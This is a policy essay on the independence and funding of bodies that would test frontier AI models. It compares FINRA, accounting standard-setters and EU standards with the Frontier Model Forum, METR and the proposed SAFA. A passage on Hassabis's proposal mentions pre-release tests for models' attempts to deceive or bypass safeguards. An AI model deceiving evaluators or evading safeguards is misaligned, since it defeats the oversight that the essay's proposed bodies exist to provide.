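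Review before expulsion protects a firm from a mistaken or vindictive regulator, but it can also let a firm that has mistreated its customers stay in business longer. After the appeal ruling, FINRA ordered Alpine's expulsion in a disciplinary case and told it to repay customers $802,678, down from $2.3 million, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*.

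### Whether an AI version would survive

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, examined whether such a body could withstand a court challenge.

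In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts much of the case for delegating AI regulation to private experts, since the US government has little AI expertise and its procedures are slow. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the government. But Frazier finds the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may overlook.

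Frazier (2026) explains in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that if the law required a certificate before a company could release an AI model, the body that issued certificates could shut a company out of the market, as FINRA can. Courts would then expect an agency to supervise that body closely. The resulting approvals, appeals and delays would remove much of the speed that made a private body attractive to Congress.

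Frazier thinks brokerage has already drifted towards government control, a shift legal scholars call the "federalization" of self-regulation. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But in 1975 Congress required SEC approval for many more rules and let the SEC change them.

Frazier proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each testing for one kind of risk under an agency that already knows the field, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking. A government centre for AI standards would define which models the rules cover and set minimum requirements for all evaluators. Private bodies could write tests and carry out audits. Decisions that block a release or impose a penalty would stay with an agency or take effect only after prompt independent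 review.

The proposal would reduce the risk of losing in court, but it has weaknesses as a safeguard. Frazier recognises that labs might shop for the most lenient evaluator. An agency with formal final authority could also approve whatever the private body recommended because it couldn't judge the tests. The Washington Examiner raised a related concern that an AI body might start with a handful of firms, whereas FINRA oversees more than 3,200, so the AI body's members shouldn't decide which companies the rules cover.

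The history of brokerage also supports light oversight less than Frazier's account might suggest. In 1990, when the NASD's Trading Committee decided that the convention on odd eighths was an internal matter, the SEC had all of its 1975 powers but wasn't using them.

Supervision may not answer every legal objection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, argues that FINRA's officials exercise executive power without being appointed as the Constitution requires, which for senior officers means Senate confirmation. Giving the SEC the last word on expulsions would not fix how those officials are appointed. If courts agreed, Congress would have to let the government choose the leaders of an AI regulator, which would shift influence over them from firms to politicians.

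### Europe's standards as law

EU law gives the European Commission a role at each stage of a harmonised standard, but the Commission can't dictate the technical content. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described the checklist it uses to assess standards. The checklist requires reproducible tests and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. When officials applied it to the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

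Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The EU's Court of Justice has relied on this oversight to treat privately written standards as law. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and stressed that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of several standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were copyrighted, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions because it found an overriding public interest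 in letting people read the rules that determine their rights and duties.

Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* that buying the full set of standards for one law can cost hundreds of euros. The law firms behind the case expected the ruling to stop national organisations from charging for standards, but CEN and CENELEC replied that it had left their copyright intact.

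If sales fall, the ruling could also make a standards body less independent, because a ministry or company that replaced the lost income with a grant could threaten to withdraw it. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna that the ruling did nothing about AI standards "being made unaccountably and behind closed doors".

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write *common specifications* itself when a standards body fails to deliver or delivers something inadequate. A firm that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows the standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write them for AI, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by JTC 21's delays.

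Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, want the Commission to use this power more readily. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would still write standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications where a product affects people whose interests conflict with its maker's, or where protecting them is politically contested. Otherwise, they argue, well-funded companies can weaken protections such as the right to privacy.

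The proposal depends on sorting subjects into the right track, and Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria. For example, a standard for software that screens job applicants might limit how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. A single clause may have to specify both how to measure the difference, which is a technical task, and how much of it is acceptable, which is a political decision. The Commission could set the limit and leave the measurement to JTC 21.

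The Commission defends the present system by arguing that standards reflect current technology and a consensus among industry and others. That is a good reason to involve companies, but the Commission could consult the same engineers while writing its own text. The stronger objection to the Commission writing the text is that companies lobby it too.

### Antitrust suits

A court can also review a private body without any agency asking it to. The steel conduit and boiler cases were both antitrust suits, and the prospect of triple damages can make such a suit worthwhile even for a small rival.

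Antitrust suits work best against pressure from a single member. The victim in each of those cases had a product to sell, a measurable loss and a reason to pay lawyers. If every firm in an industry wanted the same weak safety test, no competitor would lose sales, and the people it endangered might have no antitrust claim. Suits are also slow, and Hydrolevel had sold its assets by the time it won. Judges don't decide whether a standard is technically right, so a company can win damages while the bad standard stays in force.

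Since 2004, the law has also limited standards bodies' liability to actual losses, instead of triple damages, if they notify the government of their work and meet requirements on openness, balance and due process. This limit does not cover the companies taking part.

Government supervision can remove the threat of antitrust suits altogether. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without explanation. The Supreme Court allowed the antitrust suit, partly because the SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court refused to let investors sue over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised those commissions. People who challenge FINRA still add antitrust claims to their constitutional ones, as in a 2023 case where the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia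 refused to halt a FINRA prosecution.

An AI body without a supervising agency would be more exposed to antitrust suits than FINRA is. That might discourage its members from using a safety rule to shut out a smaller rival, but also from agreeing to delay a dangerous model, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can expect a lawsuit whatever their reasons.

### When firms lobby the reviewer

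In December 1977 the FASB told oil companies to record the cost of a dry well as a loss immediately. Many smaller producers had been spreading that cost over years, which made their profits look steadier, and they complained that the rule would drive away investors. The Energy Department and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers also had doubts. In August 1978 the SEC announced that companies could use either method, and the FASB suspended its requirement the following February.

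The SEC gave a technical reason, that neither method showed investors the value of the oil a company had found. It planned a new method that would, but abandoned the plan in 1981 because estimates of reserves were too unreliable. It never restored the FASB's rule, and American companies can still choose between the two methods. The producers didn't need to persuade the FASB, because they could also appeal to the SEC, which reviewed its rules.

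Companies still use this route. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, described companies that come in after the FASB has finished and say, "we don't like the standard", according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. He wanted them to take part earlier.

The reviewer may also have its own policy goals. SEC chair Paul Atkins wants to reduce what companies must disclose and has drawn the FASB into a plan for reports every six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan*. The FASB might favour shorter reports on their merits, but because the SEC reviews its budget and comments on its appointments, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it agreed with the SEC or was deferring to it.

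The SEC has more direct control over the PCAOB, the audit regulator. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to dismiss PCAOB board members at will. It removed the chair in 2021, and another resigned at its request in 2025, so a change of government can bring the PCAOB new leaders. Along with budget cuts for 2026, the SEC reduced the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. SEC chair Paul Atkins said this brought salaries closer to "the ethos of public service".

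Even a justified demand is hard to separate from pressure, as with the SEC's 2025 warning that it might stop accepting accounts under the IASB's rules. Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* reports that many American investors and analysts want foreign companies that use those rules to reconcile their accounts to US rules, however the IASB is funded. If the SEC did act, the IASB's supporters could attribute the decision to politics and its critics could attribute it to investor demand, and both explanations might be right.

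Formal review at least leaves a record. The SEC had to publish the reasons for its 1978 decision on oil company accounting, so critics could see when those reasons failed. When SEC chairman Arthur Levitt advised the FASB to retreat on stock options in 1994, he did not have to issue an order, invite comment or explain himself, and there was no decision to appeal.

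## Safeguards in AI industry bodies

No government agency oversees the AI industry's own bodies as the SEC oversees FINRA, so their independence depends on rules they wrote themselves and can change. This has mattered little so far because nobody has to use the recommended practices, benchmarks and software specifications they publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a body that would set the terms on which outsiders test the most powerful models before release.

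### The Frontier Model Forum

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives form the operating board that oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The funders' representatives therefore supervise the staff directly, whereas at the FASB the trustees who raise money have no say in what a standard requires.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, which exist to advance their members' common interests. FINRA has the same status, so the category does not determine whether a body is independent. But FINRA has a public majority on its board, and a government agency reviews its rules. The Forum says it does not lobby, which limits how it uses its members' money but leaves them in control.

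In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said that a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field would inform its work. Its current governance statement lists only the executive director and the operating board. Advisers could not have overruled the members, but the advisory board would have given them a way to voice disagreement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets three conditions for joining. A firm must have a record of commitment to safety, be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, and show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. These conditions exclude the hospitals, banks and universities that use the models, as well as most smaller developers. They also require the Forum, which its existing members oversee, to judge the safety records of those members' rivals.

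This structure suits a trade association that collects good practice, which is mostly what the Forum does. Its reports address a class of companies, so its staff rarely have to tell one member that its model has failed. If the Forum began to pass or fail models, nothing in its published structure would protect staff who failed a member's model.

### Paid seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation looks after shared tools for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect models to outside data and software.

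According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, a Platinum membership costs $350,000 and comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights on key policy decisions, and influence over the budget and the approval of new technical projects. All eight Platinum places are taken. The founding eight were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At W3C, by contrast, a company that pays the top rate gets one vote, the same as a small charity.

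According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its board also appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Salivio (2026) reported in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* that by February 2026 the foundation had 146 members and David Nalley, an executive at Amazon Web Services, chaired its governing board. The eight companies on the committee made up about 5% of the membership.

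Paying gives a company a say over the foundation's agenda, including which projects it takes in and funds. A small developer who wanted the foundation to take in a protocol that competes with MCP would need approval from a committee on which MCP's creator has a seat. Paying does not give a company the same power over the tools themselves. Each project has its own rules for proposing and making changes, so a Platinum member that dislikes a change to MCP has to persuade the project's maintainers, some of whom work for its rivals.

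The arrangement still offers some protection against a single member dominating. Eight large competing companies share the committee equally, and none can buy a second seat. The arrangement offers little protection against a preference that all eight share, such as keeping agents dependent on large cloud services.

### Balanced boards and shared tests

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, tried to protect its independence by balancing its board. In January 2017 it named six directors from companies and six from outside. One of the outsiders was Dario Amodei of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit research lab, so it was accurate to count him as one. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took large investments, and an OpenAI researcher on any such board would have become an industry representative without changing jobs. A balance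 rule needs someone to check each director's category every year, as well as on appointment.

The Partnership on AI's balanced board did not give outsiders power over the member companies, which could discuss an issue and then carry on as before. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

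MLCommons, a consortium of chip makers, AI companies and universities, relies more on rivalry and secrecy. Its best-known tests, MLPerf, measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies that submit results review each other's entries before publication, and chip makers have a strong incentive to catch a competitor that cheats. But this rivalry would not lead them to create a test on which all their chips did badly.

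MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 prompts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024, and kept half of them private. Developers could practise on the public half but could not train their models to pass the real test. After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI similarly withheld some solutions from OpenAI.

### Evaluators that refuse the labs' money

METR, a California non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, went further than any of these bodies to keep its funding independent. It relied on donations and, up to 2025, took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies gave it free model access and computing credits.

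AI companies' control over access gave them influence even over evaluators that refused their money. In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, for which OpenAI had shared confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not pay for the evaluation, but its communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR stated that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and it remained free to publish anything it could learn from the public version of the model.

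The access problem is general. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain that companies currently decide whether to give evaluators access, under a non-disclosure agreement and separately for each release. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report therefore risks losing access to the next model. This threat meets the conditions that Bachrach and Baratz set out, because the evaluator knows what the lab wants, depends on access to the next model and can easily believe that the lab would withhold it.

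A funding cap that counted only cash would miss a body's dependence on computing power lent by AI labs. Suppose that ten organisations, three of them AI labs, each pay $3 million towards a testing body's $30 million budget. Each lab also lends computing power worth $10 million. The body meets a 10% cap on each funder's share of cash, but each lab supplies $13 million of the body's $60 million in total resources, or 22%, and the three together supply 65%. A cap that included the value of lent computing power would apply to these larger shares.

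Buying its own computers would not make an evaluator fully independent. If it tests a model on the lab's servers, the lab can record the questions, so the test stays secret only if the lab chooses not to look. If the lab instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the evaluator has to guard them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A government laboratory could host the tests securely, but the evaluator would then need the government's permission to work.

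### From a federal watchdog to a private one

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, with federal oversight and a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

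The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that exceeded certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would share it up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking ability, biological risk and attempts to deceive or bypass safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would update its tests often, perhaps quarterly, and would eventually write secret ones without the labs' help.

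Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis wanted most of the watchdog's board to be independent. He wanted it to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source world. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

Hassabis does not say in his essay who would decide that the voluntary tests are effective and robust enough to become compulsory. A lab that wants to avoid compulsory tests has an incentive to keep finding flaws in them, and some of those flaws would be real, since the science of testing AI is young.

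Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The proposal would let both AI companies and Wall Street firms help set safety standards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, and the president had not yet seen it. It remained unclear how the regulator would raise money and what the SEC would do.

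Giving banks a role might have been the most useful part of that proposal. Banks buy AI systems and worry about hackers who use them, so a weak security test would hurt them even if every lab liked it. Few of the other designs give an organised role to customers who could resist industry-wide pressure. The choice of the SEC is harder to defend on technical grounds, because it has long supervised a private regulator but has no experience testing AI models.

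The federal route stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had advised President Trump against the idea. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li 李, in Chinese), which relays The Information's reporting, adds that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

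According to these reports, the three labs had preferred a body with federal oversight, but other companies lobbied against it. Without outside review, the three can now write the charter alone, which suits anyone who prefers a lenient regulator.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported. On 24 September The Information published the plan for a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

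According to Li, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that already does some testing. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

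That undecided question matters for SAFA's independence. The evidence from bond ratings and pollution audits is about raters and auditors judging the individual clients who pay them, and SAFA would be doing the same if it tested its founders' models. If it only licensed auditors, someone would still have to choose and pay them. SAFA could copy the lottery and central pool from the Gujarat trial, but only a few auditors can test a frontier model, so the lottery would have few to choose from.

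The working group was also discussing names for chief executive, chair and other senior posts, including Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not contacted everyone on its list, but the three labs had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界 (JRJ), in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan had left his post as a White House adviser on AI in June.

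Independence would be hard to define in such a small field, as two possible scientific advisers show. Beth Barnes founded METR, which has avoided taking money from the labs. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. That seat would probably count as a material tie under FINRA's rule for public governors, but it need not rule out a scientific adviser who has no vote and declares the connection.

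On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that covers independent audits, controls to monitor what models can do, and a committee on each company's board to review reports on those controls. Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. He continued to oppose federal legislation.

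The commitment brings in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted the federal plan, but it does not create a body to define an adequate audit. SAFA could do that. Having six equal funders would also reduce each firm's share to 17%, but the funders would be less independent of one another than they appear, because Google has invested in Anthropic and Nvidia has invested in several of the others.

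### Who should write the rules

The heads of the three labs agree that outsiders should test the strongest models but disagree about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis wants the FINRA-style body. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

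Under Amodei's proposal, taxpayers would fund the agency, so firms could not threaten to stop paying. The proposal would also avoid the constitutional limits on private regulators. But the agency would still depend on the firms' knowledge. For years the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, which had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, that killed 346 people in total. An AI agency short of experts could easily end up delegating in the same way.

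According to Axios, an export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established rules to follow. Amodei's proposed agency would at least work under published rules. But its leaders would answer to the president, and the PCAOB's experience in 2025 and 2026 shows how quickly a new administration can change a regulator's leadership and budget.

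Hassabis's best argument for a private body is that it could charge the labs, so it would be more likely to afford testing than an agency on a civil service pay scale. People who can test a frontier model can earn very large salaries at a lab, and the tests need a great deal of computing power. The same argument explains why FINRA's budget is so much larger than those of the other bodies. However, it supports charging the labs a fee more clearly than letting them decide how much to give.

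Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes letting AI companies set their own rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the labs' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It says that developers have retreated from earlier safety promises over the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a government regulator set standards using evidence from industry, government analysts and independent researchers.

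ARI adds a ratchet, under which standards could never fall below a level already set. This would protect against the gradual weakening that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but it would also make mistakes permanent. If a required test turned out to measure the wrong thing, the regulator would need a way to replace it without being accused of lowering the standard. Valid technical complaints from companies would have no better chance of succeeding than weak ones.

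#### Keeping industry money out of the specifications

The Council on Foreign Relations plan would separate three jobs, structurally and financially, from the start: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the shared testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications, to keep AI companies' funding from influencing them. The labs could pay for the shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, which could make it available to every evaluator.

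The labs' money can do the least harm if it pays for shared testing computers and other funders pay for writing the specifications. A lab that helps pay for the computers gains little influence over any one verdict, especially if its competitors rely on the same machines. Writing specifications also costs less than testing. W3C operates on less than $9 million a year, and the FASB on about $55 million. A foundation or a modest public grant could pay for a specification body of that size, but probably not for the computing power to test every frontier model.

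If AI standards bodies were banned from taking industry money, their specifications would still depend on the labs' engineers, and excluding those engineers would make the specifications worse. The IETF's experience suggests letting the engineers argue for a design but requiring the standards body to answer their arguments in public. The IEEE's experience suggests requiring engineers to name their employer and giving each employer one vote.

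Whoever pays for the specifications would also have power over them. If Congress provided the neutral funding, a dispute like the one over the FASB's tax disclosure rule could affect that funding. Several foundations and governments could share the cost, but many foundations that fund AI safety work have donors who made their money in technology.

Funding rules do not solve every difficulty facing AI industry bodies. A test of whether a model can help to build a weapon may produce a finding too dangerous to publish, leaving outsiders without the evidence they need to judge whether the body stayed independent. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may also hesitate to accept verdicts from a body that American companies pay for. The science is unsettled too, since models quickly reach the top of a benchmark and then change again after certification.

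#### An insurer that its customers own

A proposal in Lawfare, an online journal about law and national security, would instead use a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by the firms it covers. When one firm causes damage, the others help pay for it, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A lab that wanted to skip a test would be asking its rivals to accept more financial risk.

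After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Their mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. In this case, unusually, the companies' shared interest favours strict standards.

Insurance premiums restrain AI firms only to the extent that the law makes those firms pay for harm. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply, according to Duball. An insurer can't price a risk well if nobody knows who is liable. Higher premiums would also be a weak restraint against the worst outcomes, where the damage could exceed everything the labs own.

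### Rules that could shut out competitors

Critics fear that a body run by the largest labs would protect them from competition. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also wants guardrails but objects to who would write them. He accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported.

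Cohere competes with the three labs, but its complaint could still be right. A requirement that costs a large company little and a small one a great deal, such as a dedicated security team of a fixed size, would give SAFA's founders the same opportunity to hurt a rival that the established firms had in the boiler and conduit cases.

Hassabis tried to answer this objection in advance. His plan exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, lets anyone whose model meets the benchmarks qualify as a frontier lab, and gives open-source developers a place on the board. It would also apply the rules to frontier models from any country. The exemption depends on where the body sets its thresholds, because low ones would burden small developers and high ones could let a lab's second-best model escape testing.

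SAFA's draft rules on this are less generous, as far as reports describe them. Li writes that SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not decided who could become a member, so those developers might have to follow rules they had no vote on. Some people in the industry worried about this, and one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much.

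Open models raise a further problem because anyone can download and change their published weights, and a standards body cannot recall a model after finding a fault. This is a good reason to test open models carefully before release. It also gives the three labs, which earn most of their money from closed models, a respectable argument for a rule that would hurt their cheapest competitors. An outsider can tell a rule made for safety from one made to protect the labs by checking whether the body would apply the same threshold of danger to open and closed models and publish the evidence behind it.

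Anyone who distrusts SAFA has another forum. In June 2026 a committee accredited by ANSI, the International Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), began work on a framework for managing frontier AI risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. ANSI's rules on balance and dominance apply to the committee, and an excluded firm can appeal. The committee will probably work more slowly than three companies that agree with one another, and it won't test models. If both bodies publish standards, labs can choose whichever is easier to meet.

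### The three-lab plan and the usual safeguards

The table compares Hassabis's proposal with SAFA. "Unknown" means that the reports of September 2026 do not settle the point.

| Safeguard | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payer's share | Absent | Unknown |
| Compulsory fee | Unknown | Absent, since no law supports it |
| Many payers | Unknown; frontier labs are few | Absent at the start, with three founders |
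| Limit on each firm's votes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent majority on the board | Met | Unknown |
| Staff kept apart from payers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disclosure of payers, affiliations and proceedings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recusal | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government review | Met | Absent |
| Guaranteed access to models | Absent at first, met once tests become compulsory | Unknown |
| Penalties for failing | Exclusion from the US market, once tests become compulsory | Unknown |

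SAFA is not confirmed to have any of the safeguards. Its founders could quickly settle most of those whose status is unknown by writing them into the charter, and publishing minutes, naming employers and requiring recusal would cost almost nothing. The two missing safeguards that depend on the law are harder to add, because only the government can review SAFA's decisions or compel labs to pay. SAFA could seek more funders simply by inviting them, though Meta's and Nvidia's hostility to the federal plan suggests that some might decline.

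If each of the three founders had one vote, any two could outvote the third, and Google's stake in Anthropic already links two of them. If decisions had to be unanimous, each lab could veto a test that it expected to fail. An independent majority would solve these problems only if the labs did not choose the independent members. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about standards for companies' climate commitments, calls for industry to have no part in choosing the non-industry representatives. Under that rule, the working group could not pick SAFA's independent directors. A university association or a scientific academy could nominate them instead.

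Coordinating a slowdown in AI development, as Hassabis suggested the body might do, would be riskier for SAFA than for the federal version, because no agency would supervise the agreement and so help shield it from antitrust suits. SAFA's lawyers might therefore advise it to avoid the subject, even though three worried labs created SAFA partly in response to calls for a slower pace.

Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, and that Bill Gates was among those who said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Unlike a broker that FINRA expels, a lab that failed SAFA's tests could leave and release its model anyway. SAFA could publish the failure, or its members could sign contracts that bind them to delay a release and pay damages if they don't. Large customers could also refuse to buy uncertified models, much as browser users and websites give internet standards force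 by using them. But a customer who wants the most capable model may not wait for a certificate.
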